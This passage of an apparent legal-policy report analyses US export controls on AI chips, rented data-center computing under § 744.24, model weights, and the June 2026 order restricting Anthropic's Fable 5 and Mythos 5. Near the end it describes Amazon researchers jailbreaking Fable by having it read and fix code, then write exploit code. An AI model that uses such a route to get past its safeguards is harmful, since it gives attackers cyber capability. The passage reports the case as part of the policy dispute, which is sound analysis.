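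The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for favored buyers. It sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* explains that the first tier would have been exempt from licensing, the second would have had a presumption of approval, and the third, which included China, a presumption of denial. Each second-tier country would have had a general allocation capped at 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H200 chips.

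Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. The rescission also removed 4E091, the code for AI model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and a license exception for shipments that are part of chip manufacturing.

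The AI Diffusion Rule never restricted a shipment in practice, but its idea that some countries are neither allies nor rivals returned on a much smaller scale in November 2026, when BIS named five countries instead of sorting the whole world into tiers.

### The H200 and China

For most of this period, an application to send an H200 to China faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse it unless the applicant gave them a reason not to. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for some chips, but kept the license requirement.

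To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 passes easily, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other example in the rule, passes narrowly, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000. Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H200, fails both tests, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000. BIS appears to have set the limits just high enough to admit the MI325X.

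The exporter must also certify a long list of facts and supply evidence for many of them. The main conditions are:

- Sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau will not exceed half of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
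- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users, who must not get remote access to them either.
- The buyer screens its remote users, and the exporter gives BIS a list of any from China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the application didn't disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests each shipment there before export. It may test a sample of its own choosing.

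BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, which has two odd results. A chip shipped directly from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring it to the United States first to get case-by-case review. And a Chinese company gets case-by-case review for a chip going to its data center in Beijing, but a presumption of denial for the same chip going to its data center in Malaysia. The second result is odd because it seems harder for US officials to inspect a building in Beijing. The rule includes no explanation, but a possible reason is that the Chinese government was less likely to object to chips it could supervise.

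In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who oversees BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

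The Chinese government was also an obstacle. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that in August it let ByteDance and Tencent receive limited numbers of H200s under its own import licenses. According to James, each company had US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Hong Kong would have satisfied both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

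On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending October 25. The US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and several had each received about 10,000 H200s.

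According to the same story, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. If all of them had come from that quarter's sales, the sales figure would mean Nvidia charged $4,000 per chip, far below any plausible price for an H200. Either many of the chips came from other sales or the estimate is too high.

The January policy remains in effect despite Nvidia's halt, so an exporter can still apply for a license. But a US license is of little use to a Chinese buyer whose own government won't let the chips in.

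### Five more countries

The November 2026 rule also requires a license to transfer advanced chips within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The requirement doesn't apply if the chips are for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in the United States. The party sending them must file reports instead. So if Microsoft builds a data center in Malaysia, its suppliers can send H200s there without a license under this provision. If a Malaysian phone company or a Japanese or German cloud company builds one there, a license is needed. The exclusion makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more, or can punish them more easily. It also gives American companies a considerable advantage over local competitors,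 who have to wait for a license to get the same chips.

American ownership does not exempt a data center from the separate control on renting computing power to Chinese companies. A US-owned data center in Singapore might not need a license based on its location, but it might still need one if it rents to Chinese companies.

BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements for chips, or a less favorable country group. Companies that take part in it could be added to the Entity List. The rule took effect on November 19, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way.

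In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work on the rule and written it. Agencies often consult each other on export rules, but the issuing agency rarely announces that others wrote the rule.

### What a foundry must presume

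The controls described so far depend on someone knowing what a chip can do, but a foundry, which makes chips to other firms' designs, may not know. It receives a layout, while the designer knows how fast the finished chip will run and who will buy it. A Chinese company could use a front company to order a powerful processor and describe it as something else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) created a presumption that advanced logic chips, made with processes of roughly 16 nanometers or below, belong in 3A090.a. Foundries and packagers must also presume that these chips are for data centers.

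The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **Route (a):** the chip's designer is one that the US government has approved or authorized.
- **Route (b):** the foundry itself verifies that the finished chip is below the limit, normally 30 billion transistors.
- **Route (c):** a packaging company that the US government has approved verifies this.

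The number of transistors is a rough substitute for TPP, but a foundry can estimate it from the silicon without trusting the designer. The H200 has about 80 billion transistors. The count must cover everything in the final package, because a designer could otherwise order several small pieces of silicon and have them joined into one large processor.

Since November 2026, only route (a) has been open to designers that are located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or one of the five newly listed countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. 이 explains that the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in Southeast Asia that keeps each chip under the transistor limit and has it made in South Korea or Taiwan.

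The change also affects designers with no connection to China or AI. Suppose a small Singaporean company designs a network-switch chip with 10 billion transistors and orders it from a Korean foundry. Before November, the foundry could verify the transistor count and ship the chip without a license. Now, unless the designer gets approved or authorized status, the foundry must presume the chip is an advanced AI chip, which requires a license to send to Singapore. The smaller designers who relied most on the other two routes are also the least likely to have that status already.

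Korean packaging companies may also lose business. Six of the 24 approved packagers, including Samsung Electronics, are Korean, and their approval no longer helps designers from the affected countries.

### The government's share of the revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China, in return for export licenses. President Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. The White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details, and Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

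There were two obvious legal problems. The first was that ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering an export license application. The second was the Constitution's ban on export taxes. Peter Harrell, who had worked on international economic policy in the Biden White House, was among the first to raise the constitutional problem.

The administration never published a full legal defense of the 15 percent arrangement. It could have argued that the companies agreed to pay, so the money was neither a tax nor a fee, though a company that can't sell without a license can't easily refuse. It could also have argued that ECRA bars only charges for handling the paperwork, not payments for permission to sell. That reading is hard to accept because it would forbid a $50 processing charge but allow the government to take hundreds of millions of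 dollars for the license itself.

The constitutional argument against the 15 percent looks strong too. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbor charge on exports because exporters paid according to the value of their cargo, which did not fairly match their use of the harbor. A share of sales revenue has the same defect, and Nvidia would apparently get no service in return.

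For the H200, the administration raised the rate to 25 percent and changed the legal basis. In January 2026 it imposed a tariff on certain advanced chips under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the President to restrict imports that threaten national security. Under an export policy issued at about the same time, Nvidia can get case-by-case review only if it exports the chips from the United States after a laboratory there tests them. Chips from Taiwan therefore have to enter the country, which triggers the tariff. On this theory, the government is taxing an import, which the Constitution allows, and charging nothing for the export license.

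This is a better argument than any for the 15 percent. The tariff is based on a statute, and the testing requirement serves its own purpose, letting BIS check that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. Critics can still reply that the tariff is in substance an export tax. It exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mainly on chips passing through the country. Customs law also normally refunds most of the duty on goods re-exported unused, so the tariff raises money only if the government withholds that refund. The government has also just decided that China may have these chips, so it is hard to explain why bringing them to an American laboratory for a few days on the way there threatens national security.

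Others object to the policy even if it is legal. Christopher Padilla, a former export control official in the George W. Bush administration, said of the original deal that export controls exist to protect national security, not to raise revenue. If a chip would help the Chinese military, a payment to the US Treasury does not make it less useful to them, and if it would not, ECRA gives the government little reason to restrict it. A defender could answer that many cases fall in between and that a tariff at least raises the price for Chinese buyers, but the H200 conditions already address the security risks directly through the volume cap, user screening and testing.

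A court may never settle the question. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest right to sue but little reason to, because they might lose the licenses if they won. The sums are large enough to matter to the government. If customs officers valued the chips at their selling price, a 25 percent tariff on the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold to China in its last reported quarter would come to $600 million.

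## Renting AI chips in a foreign data center

The controls described so far depend on which company receives a chip, so a Chinese AI lab could avoid them by renting chips in another country. For example, a Malaysian company could buy 2,000 H200s for a data center in Johor and rent them to a lab in Beijing. The lab's engineers would log in over the internet, upload their data, train a model and download the result. The chips would stay in Malaysia, and the Malaysian company would still own them. The lab would get nearly everything it would get from buying the chips, but the owner could cut off its access.

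Until November 2026, US rules mostly allowed renting AI chips in a foreign data center. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, calls this a loophole in the limits on selling chips to China and names Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, as a suspected seller of remote access to chips.

### Computing time as a service

The loophole goes back to a January 2009 advisory opinion, issued when cloud computing was fairly new. Advisory opinions are BIS's answers to companies' questions about how the EAR apply to their plans. In this one, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

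Renting out computing time is not an export, by definition, because the company doesn't send its customer an item. The processor stays in the data center, and only the customer's data and results cross the network. If the customer uploads a controlled design file to a foreign server, the customer is the exporter, not the cloud company.

BIS took a similar view of software on American servers. Foreigners could use it remotely as long as they couldn't download it and didn't receive any code, license key or controlled technology. (Hosted AI models raise a related question, but their users are buying a model's answers rather than the use of a chip.)

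The law therefore treated buying chips and renting them differently. The headquarters requirement applied if a Chinese company owned the data center, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating abroad. But if a Malaysian company owned the data center and the Chinese company was only a customer, the cloud opinions suggested that the rental needed no license.

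BIS made a limited attempt to address rentals in a policy statement on May 13, 2025. It warned that existing controls might require a license when a supplier knows both that a foreign cloud company will use the chips to train an AI model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning also covered data centers that already had chips and switched to such work, and Americans who support such training even if no chip moves.

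This guidance applied existing rules and added none. It did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and whether it applied depended on facts that suppliers rarely have. For example, a lab can train a general-purpose chatbot and later give it to an intelligence agency, and the company that sold the servers has no obvious way to find out.

### What § 744.24 requires

In November 2026 BIS added § 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the sender has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The requirement applies even if the computing has no military purpose.

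The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies when a Chinese company wants the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, so the rules still favor renting chips over owning them.

Morrison Foerster lists the covered items as chips under 3A090 (but not the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c), servers under 4A090, the matching .z items, and related software and technology. Chips just below the 3A090 limits are not on this list. A Malaysian data center could apparently rent 10,000 Nvidia H20s to a Chinese lab without triggering § 744.24, although their combined TPP would be nearly twice the rule's threshold. BIS could still restrict those chips by other means, such as an is-informed letter.

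"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, and the license requirement depends on what the sender knows at the time of the transaction. If a distributor sells 2,000 H200s to a Thai cloud company that has announced a contract to rent most of them to Alibaba, the distributor needs a license. If the cloud company has only Thai customers and no plans to change that, § 744.24 doesn't apply, though the separate requirement for Thailand and four other countries might.

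The headquarters test depends on the customer's corporate family, not on where its engineers work. It covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company, but not a French carmaker, even if staff at the carmaker's Beijing branch use the chips. The test is harder to apply to a startup whose Chinese founders move its headquarters to Singapore. If the move is genuine and no Chinese parent remains, the startup seems to fall outside the test. But BIS also requires data centers, foundries and chip exporters to check customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 countries or Macau.

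A lab also can't avoid the rule by using a middleman, because the rule covers "direct or indirect" access and computing provided "to or for" a covered company. If a Japanese reseller rents 1,000 H200s and passes them on to ByteDance, the chips count. They probably also count if a contractor in Dubai uses them to train a model for ByteDance.

A license can also become necessary long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Thai data center buys 2,000 H200s to serve Thai banks, loses the banks' business a year later, and offers to rent the chips to a lab in Shenzhen. The chips stay in Thailand, but the change of use is an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license before it serves the lab. According to Morrison Foerster, this requirement applies even to someone who had no part in the original export, such as a company that bought the chips secondhand.

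The EAR's *de minimis* rule generally exempts a foreign-made product from US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value, 25 percent for most destinations. Section 744.24 also removes this exemption for covered US-origin items, in what Morrison Foerster describes as a "see-through" provision. If a Taiwanese company builds a machine in which US-origin chips make up 10 percent of the value, the chips remain controlled inside it when the company knows that the machine is for a prohibited data center use.

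The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video in a feed or suggests products to a shopper. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping app can therefore use thousands of H200s in Singapore to suggest products. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a data center that rents out whole servers may not be able to tell which the customer is doing. Operators will probably have to rely on contractual promises and on whatever they can infer from how the customer uses the machines.

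### Counting to 12 million TPP

Computing power is "significant" under § 744.24 if it exceeds 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. For an H100 or H200, with a TPP of 15,832, the calculation is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So 757 chips are just under the threshold and 758 are just over it. Nvidia's standard server for these chips holds eight, so a data center could provide 94 full servers but not 95. For the newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, it is:

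12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

The limit is therefore 333 chips. Unless BIS raises the threshold, it will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips get faster.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers" taken together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Malaysian company rents H200s to the same Chinese lab at two sites:

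| | H200s | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A alone | 500 | 7,916,000 | No |
| Site B alone | 400 | 6,332,800 | No |
| A and B, linked | 900 | 14,248,800 | Yes |

Neither site needs a license under § 744.24 if the company keeps their networks separate, but both do if it connects them so that the lab can use all 900 chips as one system.

Without this provision, a company could split a large cluster into small buildings and run a cable between them. Linking data centers is also becoming normal because the largest AI clusters are outgrowing single sites, and Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). But many ordinary cloud companies also copy data and shift work between sites, and it isn't clear how much of this makes two sites a "unified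 whole". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to D:5 customers from the rest, and that they comment to BIS by January 19, 2027 on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

It is also unclear whether chips rented by different customers count together toward the threshold. The preamble refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in others. If ten unrelated Chinese firms rent 100 H200s each, no single firm comes near the threshold, but their combined total exceeds it, so a cautious operator would count them together.

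BIS says it wants to restrict computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, its leading model of December 2024. The same training would take about five months on 757 H800s, which together fall just under the 12 million TPP threshold. A Chinese lab can therefore still train a model of that class on rented chips without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. Matching the leading models of late 2026 on so few chips would be much harder, especially when rivals are building clusters of more than 100,000 chips.

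TPP also measures speed rather than total work. A lab that rents 700 H200s for a year gets far more computing than one that rents 800 for a weekend, but only the second rental is over the threshold.

### Why BIS licenses the chips and not the rental

BIS requires a license to send or transfer powerful chips if they are expected to be rented out remotely. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm of that name, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but legally the license is for sending or transferring the chips. A city with no power over taxi fares could do something similar by requiring a permit to sell cars to taxi companies.

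BIS probably took this roundabout approach because ECRA covers only a few activities besides the movement of items, and renting out computing time to a commercial AI lab is not one of them. If BIS had declared the rental itself an export, it would have had to abandon the reasoning of its cloud opinions and perhaps defend the change in court. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it.

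The distinction often makes little practical difference for a foreign data center, because taking on a large Chinese customer can itself be an in-country transfer. It matters much more for data centers in the United States. A chip that an American supplier delivers to Virginia has not been exported, and an in-country transfer can only happen in a foreign country. So a Chinese lab could rent 5,000 H200s in Virginia without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. The limits on Americans' support for weapons programs and foreign military intelligence would still apply, but they don't cover ordinary commercial training.

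This is an odd gap in a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, because a lab can train the same model in Virginia or Johor. One could still defend it because US officials can inspect a data center and demand its records much more easily in Virginia, and because American companies earn the rent.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give Commerce direct authority over rentals if Congress passed it. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Remote access here means a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could then require a license for rentals, including rentals of chips located in the United States. The bill would not ban anything on its own, since BIS would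 still have to write the rules.

The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it expired at the end of that Congress. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced the bill in 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It then went to the Senate and has not become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be introduced again.

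### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Some data centers were already providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must get a license within 90 days of November 19, by February 17, 2027. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

That is a strange penalty for operating without a required license, and it may reflect a weakness in BIS's legal position. If an operator received its chips lawfully and keeps serving the same customer in the same way, it is hard to identify a new export, reexport or transfer that would need a license. BIS can still put pressure on the operator, because a data center that can't buy new chips will soon fall behind its competitors.

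Whether these operators received their chips lawfully is disputed. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. According to Wiley, US export controls before November did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a license, which favors the operators. Operators could also cite the House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS did not already have the power the act would give it.

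BIS's best response may be to use the older headquarters requirement, which covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Malaysian company ordered 5,000 chips only because a Chinese lab had agreed to rent all of them, BIS could argue that the chips were for the lab from the start. The argument would be much weaker if a cloud company bought the chips for its customers in general and a Chinese customer came along later.

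The May 31, 2026 guidance on the headquarters requirement does not clarify the position of existing data centers. There, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told "bona fide operators" of data centers that they did not have to stop using or servicing their advanced chips "until further notice". Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) applies this to data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. But Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance does not define "bona fide operators". An operator with a large Chinese customer has to work out whether it qualifies, and whether the November rule counts as further notice.

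It may also be unclear who can answer such questions. BIS has to interpret and enforce a rule that, BIS says, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The unusual authorship does not by itself invalidate the rule, but the BIS staff who handle license applications may not know what the drafters meant by a term such as "linked data centers".

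### The effect on industry and on China

In the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. Early evidence suggests that the rule is affecting business. By December 5, SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. That total includes delayed contracts that may still go ahead once BIS grants a license or the operator finds a customer from another country.

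It is less clear how much Chinese labs will suffer. SemiAnalysis expects that they may train models in China and use foreign data centers for inference (running a finished model for users). Inference is easier than training to spread over many small sites, because each site can hold a full copy of the model and answer requests by itself. A lab might rent 700 H200s in each of several countries and stay under the threshold everywhere, as long as the sites are not linked. If the sites shift requests among themselves to balance the load, BIS could well treat them as one.

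AIAIAI.FYI reports, citing SemiAnalysis data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would equal about a million H100s. If the estimate is right, the larger Chinese labs can realistically train at home instead of renting abroad, and the rule will slow them less than Moolenaar hopes. But Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, and the labs that now lose access to foreign data centers are not necessarily the ones that have the chips.

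## Model weights and access to hosted models under the Commerce rules

A Chinese lab that rents chips still has to train its own model, but it could skip most of that work by obtaining one that an American company has already trained. The company might send the lab a copy of the weights, publish them for anyone to download, or keep them on its own servers and charge the lab to use the model. The EAR treat these cases differently, under definitions that BIS wrote for things like blueprints and ordinary computer programs.

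### Sending weights abroad

A developer in San Francisco exports its model weights if it transmits them to a company in Paris or carries them there on a drive, provided that weights count as an item. Under ECRA, only commodities, software and technology are items, and weights do not fit neatly into any of these categories. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions for a computer, but weights are numbers that a separate program reads and multiplies. Technology normally means information that an engineer can read and apply, and nobody can read weights that way.

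Whether weights are "software" or "technology" matters most inside the United States, because the deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. If weights are technology, a lab has to consider the nationality of every researcher who can open the file. If they are software, they look more like object code than source code, since a machine runs them and no person wrote them. The lab could then give a copy to a foreign employee in California without making a deemed export.

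Most commentators favor treating model weights as "technology". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the cleanest fit for export controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release of technology.

A developer that serves European customers from a data center in Ireland has to put a copy of the weights there, which is an export to Ireland even if nobody outside the company can access the file. The exclusion for encrypted data would cover a backup copy, but probably not a working copy, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

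### ECCN 4E091

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule gave weights a code of their own, 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. It covered the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers had not published them, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 H200s at 40 percent of their peak speed for 16-bit numbers. Reaching the threshold would take:

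10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 25.3 million seconds

That is about 292 days. It would take more than ten years on 757 H200s, the most that a foreign data center can rent to Chinese companies without triggering § 744.24.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for these weights, with a presumption of denial for every application. A license exception would have exempted many U.S. companies and companies from allied countries.

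According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the control also excluded closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10^26 operations. Whenever someone released a stronger open-weight model, developers would have been free to export any closed models weaker than it. This makes sense, because restricting a model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

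The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* could also cover weights produced outside the United States. It included a foreign direct product rule for weights, worded like the one for chips, that referred to a "plant" and a "major component" of a plant. In effect, the rule treated a foreign data center as a factory that produced the weights.

The AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights never restricted a transfer, because Commerce never enforced the rule. 4E091, the rule's classification for model weights, stayed in the printed regulations until November 2026, but Commerce did not rely on it when it restricted Anthropic's models that June. The classification would have been of little use anyway, because a hosted model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

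Since November, no export classification code has specifically covered model weights. If a general-purpose model's weights are subject to the EAR, they are most likely classified as EAR99. Developers then need a license only for prohibited destinations, users or uses, such as Iran, many companies on the Entity List and foreign military intelligence. The Commerce list includes entries for software specially designed to generate or deliver hacking tools, and for technology to develop such tools, but a general-purpose model is not specially designed for hacking.

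An American developer could apparently sell its weights to an ordinary commercial firm in Shanghai without a license, even though the firm would need one for the H200s to run them on. Few developers would want to sell their most valuable asset, and BIS could stop a sale it heard about by sending the developer an is-informed letter.

### Publishing weights

Under § 734.7 of the EAR, technology and software are "published" if they are available to the public without restrictions on their further dissemination. Posting them on a website that anyone can visit is enough. Published material is not subject to the EAR, except for certain encryption software and for files that machines can use to make guns. A developer that posts its model weights publicly therefore needs no license from BIS, even though people in China and Iran can download them.

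Some releases that developers call "open" would not count as published. If a developer gives weights only to applicants it approves, or forbids recipients to pass them on, it has probably not published them. A license that allows copying but forbids certain uses is a harder case, because it restricts how people use the weights rather than whom they share them with.

4E091 had the same exclusion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source AI development outside the control. Under that rule, a developer might have needed a license to send a model's weights to a hospital in Brazil, but could have published them for anyone to download, including the Chinese army, without one. The exclusion protects free access to information, a First Amendment value, and reflects the difficulty of controlling something that anyone can copy.

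### Answering a foreign user's prompts

When a customer in Berlin asks a hosted model to find a bug in a program, the prompt goes to the provider's server and the reply comes back, but the weights stay on the server. This is an export only if something controlled leaves the United States or reaches a foreign person.

The provider has not sent the model anywhere, so the government would have to argue that the provider has released it to the customer. Under the EAR, a foreign person's inspection of an item is a release only if it reveals technology or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release. The customer in Berlin never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. BIS reasoned similarly in its cloud computing opinions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department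 Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and notes that all were still on BIS's website.

The government's best reply is distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of prompts and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign labs do this to its models. With enough answers, the new model can gain some of the original's abilities, although the weights never move. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which a skilled engineer can laboriously turn back into source code. The deemed export rule nonetheless excludes object code. The comparison helps a provider with foreign users inside the United States, but it helps less with the customer in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is an export. For that customer, the provider has to rely on the simpler argument that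 no code has left its servers.

Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answer could itself be the export. If a reply contains information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool, the reply could be "technology" under the EAR, and the customer has received it. (Replies that contain military know-how raise a similar problem under the ITAR.) But this theory would cover few replies. A provider would have to judge each one by its content and the recipient's country, and ordinary replies, such as recipes, would not need a license for any country.

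### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

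This was an is-informed letter, the tool the government used in 2025 to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. BIS can send such letters privately, and they take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that often precede a regulation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has typically used them for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, often before publishing a broader rule. It found no precedent for a letter as broad as the one Anthropic received.

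Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before any export, reexport, in-country transfer or deemed export of either model. He warned of civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The requirement applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States.

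The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that people sign up for a cloud service with an email address, nobody asks for their nationality, and a cheap virtual private network hides their location.

### The jailbreak and the dispute over it

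The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to jailbreak Fable, or get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

Rozenshtein summarizes the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed controls as a last resort after the company refused. He described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged the government's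 trust in it. Separately, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed nearly all of this. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that those flaws were minor and already known. It also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a jailbreak that worked broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find one eventually, since no developer can currently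 make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

Anthropic later tested the Amazon findings on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even its own small Haiku 4.5.

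Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but they are much more specific than anything the government made public. They also measured the right thing, which is whether Fable gave attackers something they could not already get. If Kimi could do the same work, withdrawing Fable would not have kept the capability from Chinese intelligence. The government's case would be stronger if officials feared what a better jailbreak might unlock, because Fable shared its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

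### How the order ended

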